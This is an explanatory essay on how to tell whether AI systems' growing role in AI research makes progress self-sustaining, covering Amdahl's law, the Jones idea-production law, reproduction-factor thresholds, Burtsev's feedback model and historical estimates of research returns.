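# How to Tell Whether AI-Driven AI Research Has Become Self-Sustaining

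## What would it mean for AI research to sustain itself?

AI-driven AI research is research on artificial intelligence in which AI systems do part of the work. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. They also run experiments and help find faults in the training of new models. This creates a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

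The consequences depend on how strong this feedback is. If it is weak, progress still depends on companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. Strong enough feedback would keep progress speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. The two cases can look alike for years because developers have kept multiplying their inputs. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Fast progress during such growth does not by itself show that the research is self-sustaining.

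### How a new model is made

Work on a new model begins when a researcher suspects that a different network design, a new source of data or a changed training procedure would give a better result. Someone turns the idea into code and tries it on small models, because a full-size trial would cost too much. The company combines the successful ideas in one large training run, which adjusts the model's internal parameters over weeks or months, and then evaluates the resulting model for capability and safety. Researchers use the findings to come up with the next ideas.

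Of these steps, AI has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code. Claude also matches or beats skilled people at running experiments that someone else has specified. Futurism's *Creation Myth* reported that OpenAI's engineers used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug that model's own training. In evaluation, Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions with Claude succeeded.

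People's largest remaining advantage over AI is in choosing which problems are worth working on and which results to trust. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between carrying out tasks and choosing research questions. According to Fortune (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it hopes to have a system that sets its own research questions.

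Greatly speeding up one step of a project can do little to speed up the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before. Even instant coding would only halve the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It has already affected Anthropic, where human code review became the new bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

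### Measuring progress and effort

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the compute (computing power) needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better methods could match its accuracy at predicting text with 1/700 of the training compute. By this measure, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year.

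*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of discoveries to experiments is 0.5, then 1 per cent more experiments produce about 0.5 per cent more discoveries, and doubling the experiments produces about 1.41 times as many discoveries (2 to the power 0.5).

*Research effort* is the combined input to AI research from human researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing power for experiments. The usual way to calculate its growth is to weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose a company spends 40 per cent of its research budget on people, 50 per cent on experiments and 10 per cent on running AI researchers, and that these inputs grow in a year by 10, 20 and 50 per cent respectively. Research effort then grows by about 4 + 10 + 5 = 19 per cent. This method assumes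 that the company divides its budget well enough that an extra dollar would add as much research effort whichever input it was spent on.

*Training compute* is used to train the model that a company releases, *experimental compute* to test research ideas, and *inference compute* to run finished models, whether for customers or as AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90 per cent on experiments. A company that halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher can run twice as many on the same chips, but they may then have to wait for the chips that run experiments.

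Capability has no natural unit. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a single score for a model's general capability, fitted from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The estimates in Cunningham and colleagues imply that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. A 9-point lead is therefore about what four times the training compute would produce. Only differences in the score have this meaning, so a score of 150 does not represent 50% more capability than a score of 100.

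### Four claims about self-improvement

Arguments about self-improving AI tend to run together four claims:

1. Some feedback exists: AI helps to improve AI.
2. AI could do all the research.
3. The acceleration sustains itself.
4. Capability grows without bound in finite time.

None of the first three implies the next.

Feedback without full automation is common. Machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades, but neither technology can do the engineering without people. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in this sense.

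Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. In a hypothetical laboratory with no human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort of the AI workforce. But the easy discoveries come first, and each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third four, so research slows down even though it is fully automated. The assumption that discoveries get harder is plausible, because economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

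The third claim also doesn't require the second. Self-sustaining acceleration requires human labour to stay constant, but it doesn't have to be zero. A laboratory where the same hundred people keep choosing the research directions could accelerate, as long as their choices did not become the bottleneck.

The difference between the third claim and the fourth is mathematical. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Invented figures for the automated laboratory illustrate the difference.

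| As algorithmic efficiency doubles | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort doubles; the next doubling takes four times the work | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress slows |
| Effort doubles; the next doubling takes twice the work | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| Effort outgrows the work by a shrinking margin | 12, 6, 4, 3 | Acceleration without end, finite at every date |
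| Effort doubles; the next doubling takes no more work | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinitely many doublings within 24 months |

In the third row, a hundred doublings would take a little over five years, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. The equations give the fourth row whenever the feedback exceeds the threshold by a constant margin, but real feedback is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then hits a ceiling. For instance, if the low-level code that drives the chips already reaches half of its possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double it. Acceleration can therefore be self-sustaining one year but not the next. It can also be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at tuning algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while its usefulness in the rest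 of the economy improves at the old pace.

### Epidemics and chain reactions

Epidemiologists also have to distinguish growth that feeds itself from growth that comes from outside. They use the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If it is 2, one case leads to 2, then 4, then 8. If it is 0.5, 100 cases lead to 50, then 25, and the outbreak dies out after about 200 in all. A country where the number is 0.5 can still record more cases every week if travellers bring in more infections each week. Each infected arrival leads to one further case on average, counting the whole chain. AI research could be in a similar position, with new chips and staff arriving each year and the feedback amplifying what they achieve. Progress would then climb steeply, but it could not keep accelerating without those additions.

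The older comparison is with nuclear fission. Turing (1950) likened a mind to an atomic pile, or nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few "supercritical" minds build a whole theory on it. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. His question was about ideas leading to more ideas within one mind, and he did not present the comparison as a convincing argument.

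The step to machines that design machines came from Turing's wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, finds a first version in a 1959 paper of Good's, but the famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument moves from full automation to explosion without considering how hard each further improvement would be. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings a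 proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Whether that premise holds is a quantitative question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a writer on the risks of AI, called the unknown quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrated it with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi oversaw in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. As Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in steps, the neutron level rose each time and then settled. After the last step, *k* was only 1.0006, but the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

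Growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. If the multiplication factor *k* had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A *k* above one means the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the time between generations. In AI research, that would be the time it takes to turn a discovery into a model that makes further discoveries.

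Yudkowsky sketched three possible worlds. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so *k* is below one. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gains about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those adds less than 0.01. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above one and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "explosion", *k* is far above one. He argued that the explosion should be taken seriously because an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, which humans have never been able to do.

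The comparison with research breaks down in several places, and Yudkowsky himself disclaimed any argument by analogy. Nobody can count units of research ability the way one can count neutrons or infections. The equivalent for AI research is a *reproduction factor*, which is the further proportional gain in AI research productivity that one gain produces through the feedback, relative to how much harder progress has become. The threshold of one also has a different meaning. An infection with a reproduction number steadily above one spreads exponentially, with a fixed doubling time, and below one it dies out. Research progress has a fixed doubling time when the reproduction factor is exactly one. Above one, the doublings come faster and faster, and below one, progress continues but slows.

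Fermi also had a theory, from which he calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. No one can do such a calculation for AI research. Research also differs from a uranium pile in that researchers can adapt to obstacles. Human researchers who run short of chips look for methods that need fewer, and AI systems doing research might do the same, so anyone judging by today's bottlenecks may underestimate what a determined effort could achieve.

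### The disputed meaning of "recursive self-improvement"

All this is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term that Yudkowsky popularised but that has no agreed meaning. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorted current uses of the term by how much feedback each requires. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any feedback. Others require faster-than-exponential growth, and a third group requires full autonomy. Favaro and Clark are in the third group. They use the term to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and they said in June 2026 that this did not yet exist.

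That same month, in issue 460 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) kept this as the "maximalist" version and gave it a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. He added a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. He thought the prosaic version had started at Anthropic, where engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. Clark called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Even at face value, it supports the first of the four claims better than the third, because output can rise without compounding.

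OpenAI has used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in more than one sense. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, but also raises the objection that agents that code at an engineer's request are far from agents that manage the whole endeavour. In September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI said that it did not know how to achieve "full RSI" safely. Academic usage also varies. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found the same family of "self-" words used for fundamentally different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

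Some of the disagreement is substantive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but denies that this will make progress take off. By his definition, RSI requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost to friction, and he expects a lot of friction. A researcher gains much from directing three or four AI agents, and some can use thirty or forty, but few could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose the same solutions. Clark and Lambert could agree on how much code Claude writes and still disagree about how much each gain in capability adds to the next.

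## Which number could play the part of a reproduction factor?

In 1995, Charles Jones published an equation that describes how an economy accumulates ideas. Economists can use a few exponents in this equation to express how much each gain in capability adds to the next. Several recent models of self-improving AI start from the equation, which leads to a single number with a threshold of one.

### The Jones law of motion

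Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort. The law is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that sets the productivity of research. The exponent λ describes how strongly the pace of progress at any one time responds to more effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.62 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the duplication the "stepping-on-toes effect" and the loss of easy ideas the "fishing-out effect".

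Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If effort stays constant, growth slows as efficiency rises. With β equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Steady growth therefore takes ever more effort. For the growth rate to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of effort has to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, which means that

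growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β

This ratio is the return to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 2, effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains efficiency growth of about 20 per cent a year. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives λ ÷ β only while progress is steady, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this shortcut to work once AI disrupts that steady progress.

The extra effort comes from outside the equation. Jones suggested that population growth supplied it in the past, and that better technology made that growth possible. A similar loop could run much faster with AI, because a company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists.

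### From efficiency back to efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop in three steps. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort raises efficiency again. The elasticities along the loop multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 2, capability rises by 2 per cent. If the elasticity of research effort to capability is 0.3, effort rises by 0.6 per cent. A return to research effort of 1.2 turns that into a further 0.72 per cent of efficiency, so the reproduction factor is 0.72. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

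return to research effort × elasticity of effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

The condition follows from the Jones law. With people and chips fixed, a 1 per cent rise in *A* changes the speed of progress, dA/dt, in two ways. The direct effect is 1 − β per cent, which is less than 1 because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The effect through AI is λ × *m* per cent, where *m* is the product of the last two elasticities, or the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate is the speed divided by *A*, so it goes up only if the speed goes up by more than 1 per cent:

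(1 − β) + λ × m > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ × *m* > β, and dividing by β gives *r* × *m* > 1, which is the three-part condition. It holds when better AI researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down.

The condition covers only efficiency. Capability also accelerates as long as it responds to efficiency as strongly as before, but that response would weaken if models approached a ceiling.

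Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI systems and experiments into one quantity, research effort, and assume that all of it acts on the existing stock of ideas in the same way. This lets them predict what AI teams will achieve from the record of human research teams. If AI turns out to be good only at certain kinds of improvement, that record will be a poor guide.

The choice of scale for capability makes no difference, because squaring every capability score would double the elasticity of capability to efficiency and halve the elasticity of effort to capability, leaving their product unchanged. The scale for *A* does matter. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Similarly, when efficiency grows exponentially,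 its logarithm grows linearly. A reproduction factor of one therefore corresponds to steady exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency, but not necessarily in a benchmark score.

### When the return to effort is enough

Much of the debate uses a simpler test, whether *r* alone exceeds one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it for a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. They assume that research effort is proportional to *A*. Effort then grows one for one with efficiency, *m* equals 1, and the three-part condition shrinks to *r* > 1. In the Jones law, replacing *R* with a constant times *A* gives

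dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent is greater than one exactly when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, *r* is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.3. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 23 per cent, so each doubling takes 81 per cent as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues give two reasons why effort might be proportional to efficiency. If models become more efficient to run, the same chips can support proportionally more AI researchers. If training becomes more efficient, the company gets better researchers, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues call proportionality in this second case a "potentially questionable" assumption. The assumption could also be too cautious, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

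Before full automation, *r* alone can overstate or understate the reproduction factor. A company with an *r* of 1.5 has a factor of only 0.6 if doubling its efficiency raises research effort by 32 per cent (an *m* of 0.4). With an *r* of 0.8 and an *m* of 1.5, the factor is 1.2. Estimates of *r* from the history of software are therefore not enough to determine the factor. Chan and colleagues note that any factor above one is temporary, because progress will eventually run into computational and physical limits.

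### Gains that get lost on the way

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold from the mathematics of feedback with delays. Capability in this model is a number, *x*, that measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become at a fixed standard of quality. It rises by 1 when the tasks become *e* times cheaper. The speed of progress is the product of a baseline, which depends on staff, money and chips, a term that falls as the easy improvements run out, and a term that rises with the capability that the company's AI had some time earlier. Four quantities describe the feedback:

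- *Recursive gain* (*a*) is how strongly a rise in capability would raise research productivity if nothing stood in the way.
- *Operational closure* (χ) is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives the whole development process and reaches the successor model.
- *Frontier hardness* (σ) is the rate at which research productivity falls as capability rises.
- *Delay* (τ) is the time before an improvement in capability returns as higher research productivity.

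The reproduction number is the realised gain divided by the hardness:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Suppose *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, and capability rises by 0.01. Better AI could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, but half of that gain is lost, leaving 1.5 per cent. The harder problems lower productivity by 2 per cent. The reproduction number is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so research slows slightly.

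Operational closure differs from autonomy. A company whose staff check everything can still have high closure if they check it quickly and use what passes, while an AI system that works alone has low closure if most of its results fail evaluation. A review bottleneck like the one at Anthropic lowers χ because code waiting for a reviewer can't contribute to the next model.

Burtsev's condition and the three-part condition are the same when no gain is lost and no delay intervenes. To see this, let *x* be the natural logarithm of *A*, so that the speed of *x* is the growth rate of *A*. The Jones law then gives

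ln(growth rate of A) = ln δ + λ × ln R − β × x

The last term falls by β for each unit of *x*, so the hardness σ is β. Research effort rises by *m* per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, so the gain *a* is λ × *m*. With χ equal to 1, the reproduction number is λ × *m* ÷ β. Since λ ÷ β is *r*, this equals *r* × *m*, the left-hand side of the three-part condition.

Whether to multiply by the loss term χ depends on how the speedup was measured. If a company measures how much its own research sped up after it adopted a better model, the result already reflects work that got stuck in review or failed in training, so multiplying by χ would count those losses twice. A test of how well a model does research on its own leaves out those losses, so its result needs to be multiplied by χ.

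The delay before an improvement feeds back does not affect the threshold. If a company's reproduction number is exactly one, any small lead it gains over the path it would otherwise have followed stays constant. A constant lead is the same size today as it was six months ago, so the age of the improvement when it feeds back doesn't matter.

### A worked example

To show how the number can change, Burtsev measures capability on a scale, *x*, where 0 is today's level and 1 is the most that the current approach to AI can reach. Research productivity is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so halfway to the limit it is a quarter of its starting value. The exponent of 2 makes the hardness 2 ÷ (1 − *x*). The share of gains that reaches the successor follows an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 10, χ = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−10*x*)), which starts at one half and approaches one. The results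 below use a recursive gain of 3.

| Capability | Share of gain reaching the successor | Realised gain | Hardness | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The reproduction number rises above one at a capability of about 0.11 and falls back below one at about 0.30. It is the same at capabilities of 0 and 0.5, but for different reasons. At 0, half the gain is lost, and a company that completely fixed its development process would have a reproduction number of 1.5. At 0.5, almost nothing is lost, and only a stronger gain or a new approach that made progress easier could raise the number above one again.

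The feedback has a large effect even though the reproduction number exceeds one only briefly. Without feedback, the simulated company takes 24 years to reach a capability of 0.5 and 96 years to reach 0.8. With feedback and a six-month delay, it takes 12.9 and 24.7 years. A much weaker gain of 0.5 keeps the reproduction number below 0.18 throughout but still cuts the time to reach 0.8 from 96 years to 74. The comparison between runs matters more than the years themselves, because Burtsev based the timescale on surveys of expert opinion and chose the feedback values for illustration.

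### How feedback below one speeds up progress

How much a factor below one can achieve follows from the definition of *r*. Suppose that hiring, new chips and larger training runs together make research effort grow at a rate *h*. Better algorithms add further effort, equal to *m* times the growth rate of efficiency, which is *g*. On a steady path,

g = r × (h + m × g)

Writing *k* for the reproduction factor, *r* × *m*, and solving for *g* gives

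g = r × h ÷ (1 − k)

Without feedback, efficiency would grow at *r* × *h*. A constant factor *k* below one multiplies that growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), so a factor of one half doubles it. The same arithmetic applies to an outbreak that continues only because travellers keep bringing in new cases.

The table compares this multiplier with what would happen if all the outside inputs stopped growing, for the case where β is 1.

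| Reproduction factor | Steady growth, relative to no feedback | Length of each doubling relative to the last, once inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | no steady rate | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | no steady rate | 0.93 |

A company with a factor of 0.9 could thus make progress ten times as fast as it would without feedback and still slow down if it stopped adding people and chips. Reaching the faster pace would take time, because the additional research effort has to build up. During that time, outsiders would see progress accelerate year after year, as they would with a factor above one, but at 0.9 the pace would eventually level off.

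The opposite mistake is also possible. Imagine two companies whose people and chips stay fixed from now on, with β at 1 for both. The first starts out tripling its efficiency every year and has a reproduction factor of 0.5. The second starts out improving by only 20 per cent a year but has a factor of 1.1. After five years the first is still improving faster, by 34 per cent a year against 22. In the eighth year the second starts to improve faster, and by the tenth it is improving by 25 per cent a year against 18.

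Outside resources can speed up a company's AI research without bringing it closer to sustaining itself. In Burtsev's simplest model, a company with twice the staff and chips finds improvements twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so the ratio of gain to hardness stays the same. More resources could still change the ratio indirectly. For instance, extra computing power might let the company test more of what its AI proposes, so that less of the gain is lost.

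### Why nobody may notice the crossing

The pace of progress doesn't change abruptly when the reproduction factor passes one. If a company's efficiency has just doubled in 12 months, again with β at 1 and outside inputs fixed, the next doubling takes about five days longer with a factor of 0.98 and about five days less with a factor of 1.02. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency would have to be extremely precise to distinguish these cases. In practice, companies also keep adding chips and staff, which could hide the difference completely.

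Delay makes the crossing even harder to see. Burtsev calculates what happens to a small lead, such as one from an unexpected discovery. Just above the threshold, the lead grows each year by a fraction of about

v × σ × (R − 1) ÷ (1 + v × σ × R × τ)

where *R* now stands for the reproduction number and *v* for the speed of progress. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that *v* is about 1.1, and suppose that σ is 1 and *R* is 1.06, the value near the peak of the worked example. Without delay the lead would take about ten and a half years to double. A delay of six months stretches that to about 17 years. In the worked example, the reproduction number could easily be back below one by then.

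Far above the threshold, the delay limits how fast a lead can grow. Even if research itself is very fast, the lead grows by at most a factor of *R* during each delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, it can at most double every six months, however many chips the company buys. To go faster, the company has to shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile without changing the point at which it became critical.

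The cycles in AI research have very different lengths. Ord calls the time one cycle takes its "generation time", and estimates that it ranges from seconds, for an AI that improves the software through which it works, to decades, for a new chipmaking technology. Improving the main training process takes months. The shortest cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more, but point out that companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch.

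A minimum cycle length also rules out infinite growth in finite time, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle adds the square of current efficiency. Starting from 1, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If a cycle takes six months, this growth takes two and a half years, and efficiency is still finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule, with no delay, reaches infinity within the first six months. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal outcome of strong feedback. Reaching infinity would require the cycles to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

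Rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence either way. Burtsev argues that diagnosing this requires estimates of the gain and the hardness over several successive development cycles, to see whether each improvement is becoming more effective at producing the next.

### Several companies at once

Improvements also spread between AI companies through published papers, shared software, employees who change jobs, and models that competitors can use. An improvement at one company can therefore help a second company make advances that in turn help the first, and a measurement inside a single company may miss this effect.

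Burtsev arranges these effects in a matrix. Each diagonal entry is a company's own reproduction number. Each off-diagonal entry is the gain one company receives from another, divided by the hardness the receiving company faces. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains across the group multiply each round once they have settled into a stable pattern.

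Two companies can be above the threshold as a pair even if neither is above it alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 and also receives 0.4 from the other. A 1 per cent gain at both then leads to a further gain of 1.1 per cent at each, with 0.7 per cent coming from its own research and 0.4 per cent from the other's.

For any two companies that are below one on their own, the pair exceeds one when

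(1 − first company's number) × (1 − second company's number) < transfer one way × transfer the other way

Here the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The result depends on the product of the two transfers. If the second company received 0.8 from the first but gave back only 0.1, the product would be 0.08 and the pair would stay just below the threshold. If it copied everything and gave back nothing, its copying would add nothing to the group's number, however quickly it caught up. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same inequality for a single company with two kinds of progress, one in training models and one in running them. Two kinds of progress that are each too weak to sustain themselves can be strong enough together.

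In simulations, Burtsev compared a group of closed laboratories with an open group. The leading closed laboratory started with a reproduction number of exactly one, while its rivals started below one and shared little. Every member of the open group started below one, but improvements circulated freely. The open group put in 20 per cent less effort and had longer delays, yet it went from a capability of 0.5 to 0.8 in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. The inputs are invented, so the result is little help in judging whether openness speeds up real AI progress. In practice, secrecy may also protect the profits that pay for research. The simulations do show that the total can depend as much on what companies share as on what each achieves alone.

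The same reasoning extends to different fields of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential when these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, with software research fully automated but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, the model reached infinite growth within six years. Because the model is continuous, Ord's objection about delays applies to the infinity, but not to the acceleration before it.

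### Could one number hide a bottleneck?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to combining all research effort into a single quantity. The Jones law implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible for people, many weak AI researchers may not replace a strong one either.

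Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that depend on each other. AI can improve in what Tadepalli calls capability, by taking over tasks that only people could do before, or in efficiency, by getting more done per unit of inference compute on tasks it has already taken over. Both kinds of improvement have to be fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Suppose the tasks must be done in fixed proportions and people still have to do a fifth of them. By Amdahl's law, even unlimited AI labour for everything else can make research at most five times as fast as without AI. Halving people's share to a tenth raises the limit to ten times. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, the limit rises faster as people's share falls. If the elasticity of substitution, a common measure of this flexibility, is 0.5, the limits are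 25 and 100 times.

If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the fixed stock of chips supports no more AI researchers than before. The company has to spread the same AI labour across more tasks, so each further step in automation brings less.

This model has two returns where the Jones law has one. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, the efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the limit set by human work doubles. In the long run the smaller return decides the outcome, so acceleration lasts only if both exceed one. With an efficiency return of 1.5 and a capability return of 0.8, research would eventually slow down. People always keep some of the tasks in this model, but acceleration can still last if their share shrinks fast enough.

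The disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues is narrower than it looks, because both papers use the same test for acceleration at a given moment: a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology must raise the speed of progress by more than 1 per cent. The three-part product can be used for this test if its elasticities include both kinds of improvement. The two returns affect how long the acceleration can last. A company might pass the test this year because its AI is quickly taking over new tasks, then fail it a few years later because the AI labour its chips can supply is growing too slowly to do them all.

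## How much progress does extra research effort buy?

Economists estimate the return to research effort, *r*, from past human research. They measure how fast efficiency and research effort grew, then work out how much progress each increase in effort produced. Tadepalli compares published estimates for software, whose central values run from about 0.8 to 4. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow down if *r* were about 0.8 and accelerate quickly if it were about 4.

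### Two ways to estimate the return

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every thirteen. The continuous growth rates are the natural logarithm of 2 divided by each doubling time in years, or 0.92 and 0.64 a year, so *r* is about 1.4. This method needs only a starting and a final value for each series, but it assumes steady growth.

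The other method finds the exponents λ and β that make the Jones law best fit the whole history. The law has three unknowns, so the fit needs at least four measurements of efficiency, and more if the data are noisy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied both methods to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They measured effort by the number of tests that the project's testing platform completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.4, but the fitted law gave only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

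The fitted exponents help explain the gap. With λ at 0.39, growth of 23 per cent in testing raises the pace of progress by about 9 per cent a year, but with β at 0.48, efficiency growth of 55 per cent lowers it by about 26 per cent. Efficiency could not have kept growing that fast, and dividing the growth rates overstates the effect of extra testing because it includes gains that came from easy early improvements. Part of the 55 per cent also came from a single jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network.

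The ratio can also be too low when a company suddenly doubles its research effort, because efficiency takes time to catch up.

### What the record shows

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. For the United States as a whole, they measured efficiency by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of university graduates. According to Erdil and colleagues, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and his colleagues' own method gave a ratio of about 0.32.

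Their finding that steady progress takes ever more research also held in individual industries, but the return in an industry could still exceed one. Chip research, for example, needed more and more people, but the gains outpaced the growth in effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an earlier estimate by Davidson of a return of about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. By these figures, each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing five to seven times, although Eth and Davidson think they may be somewhat too high.

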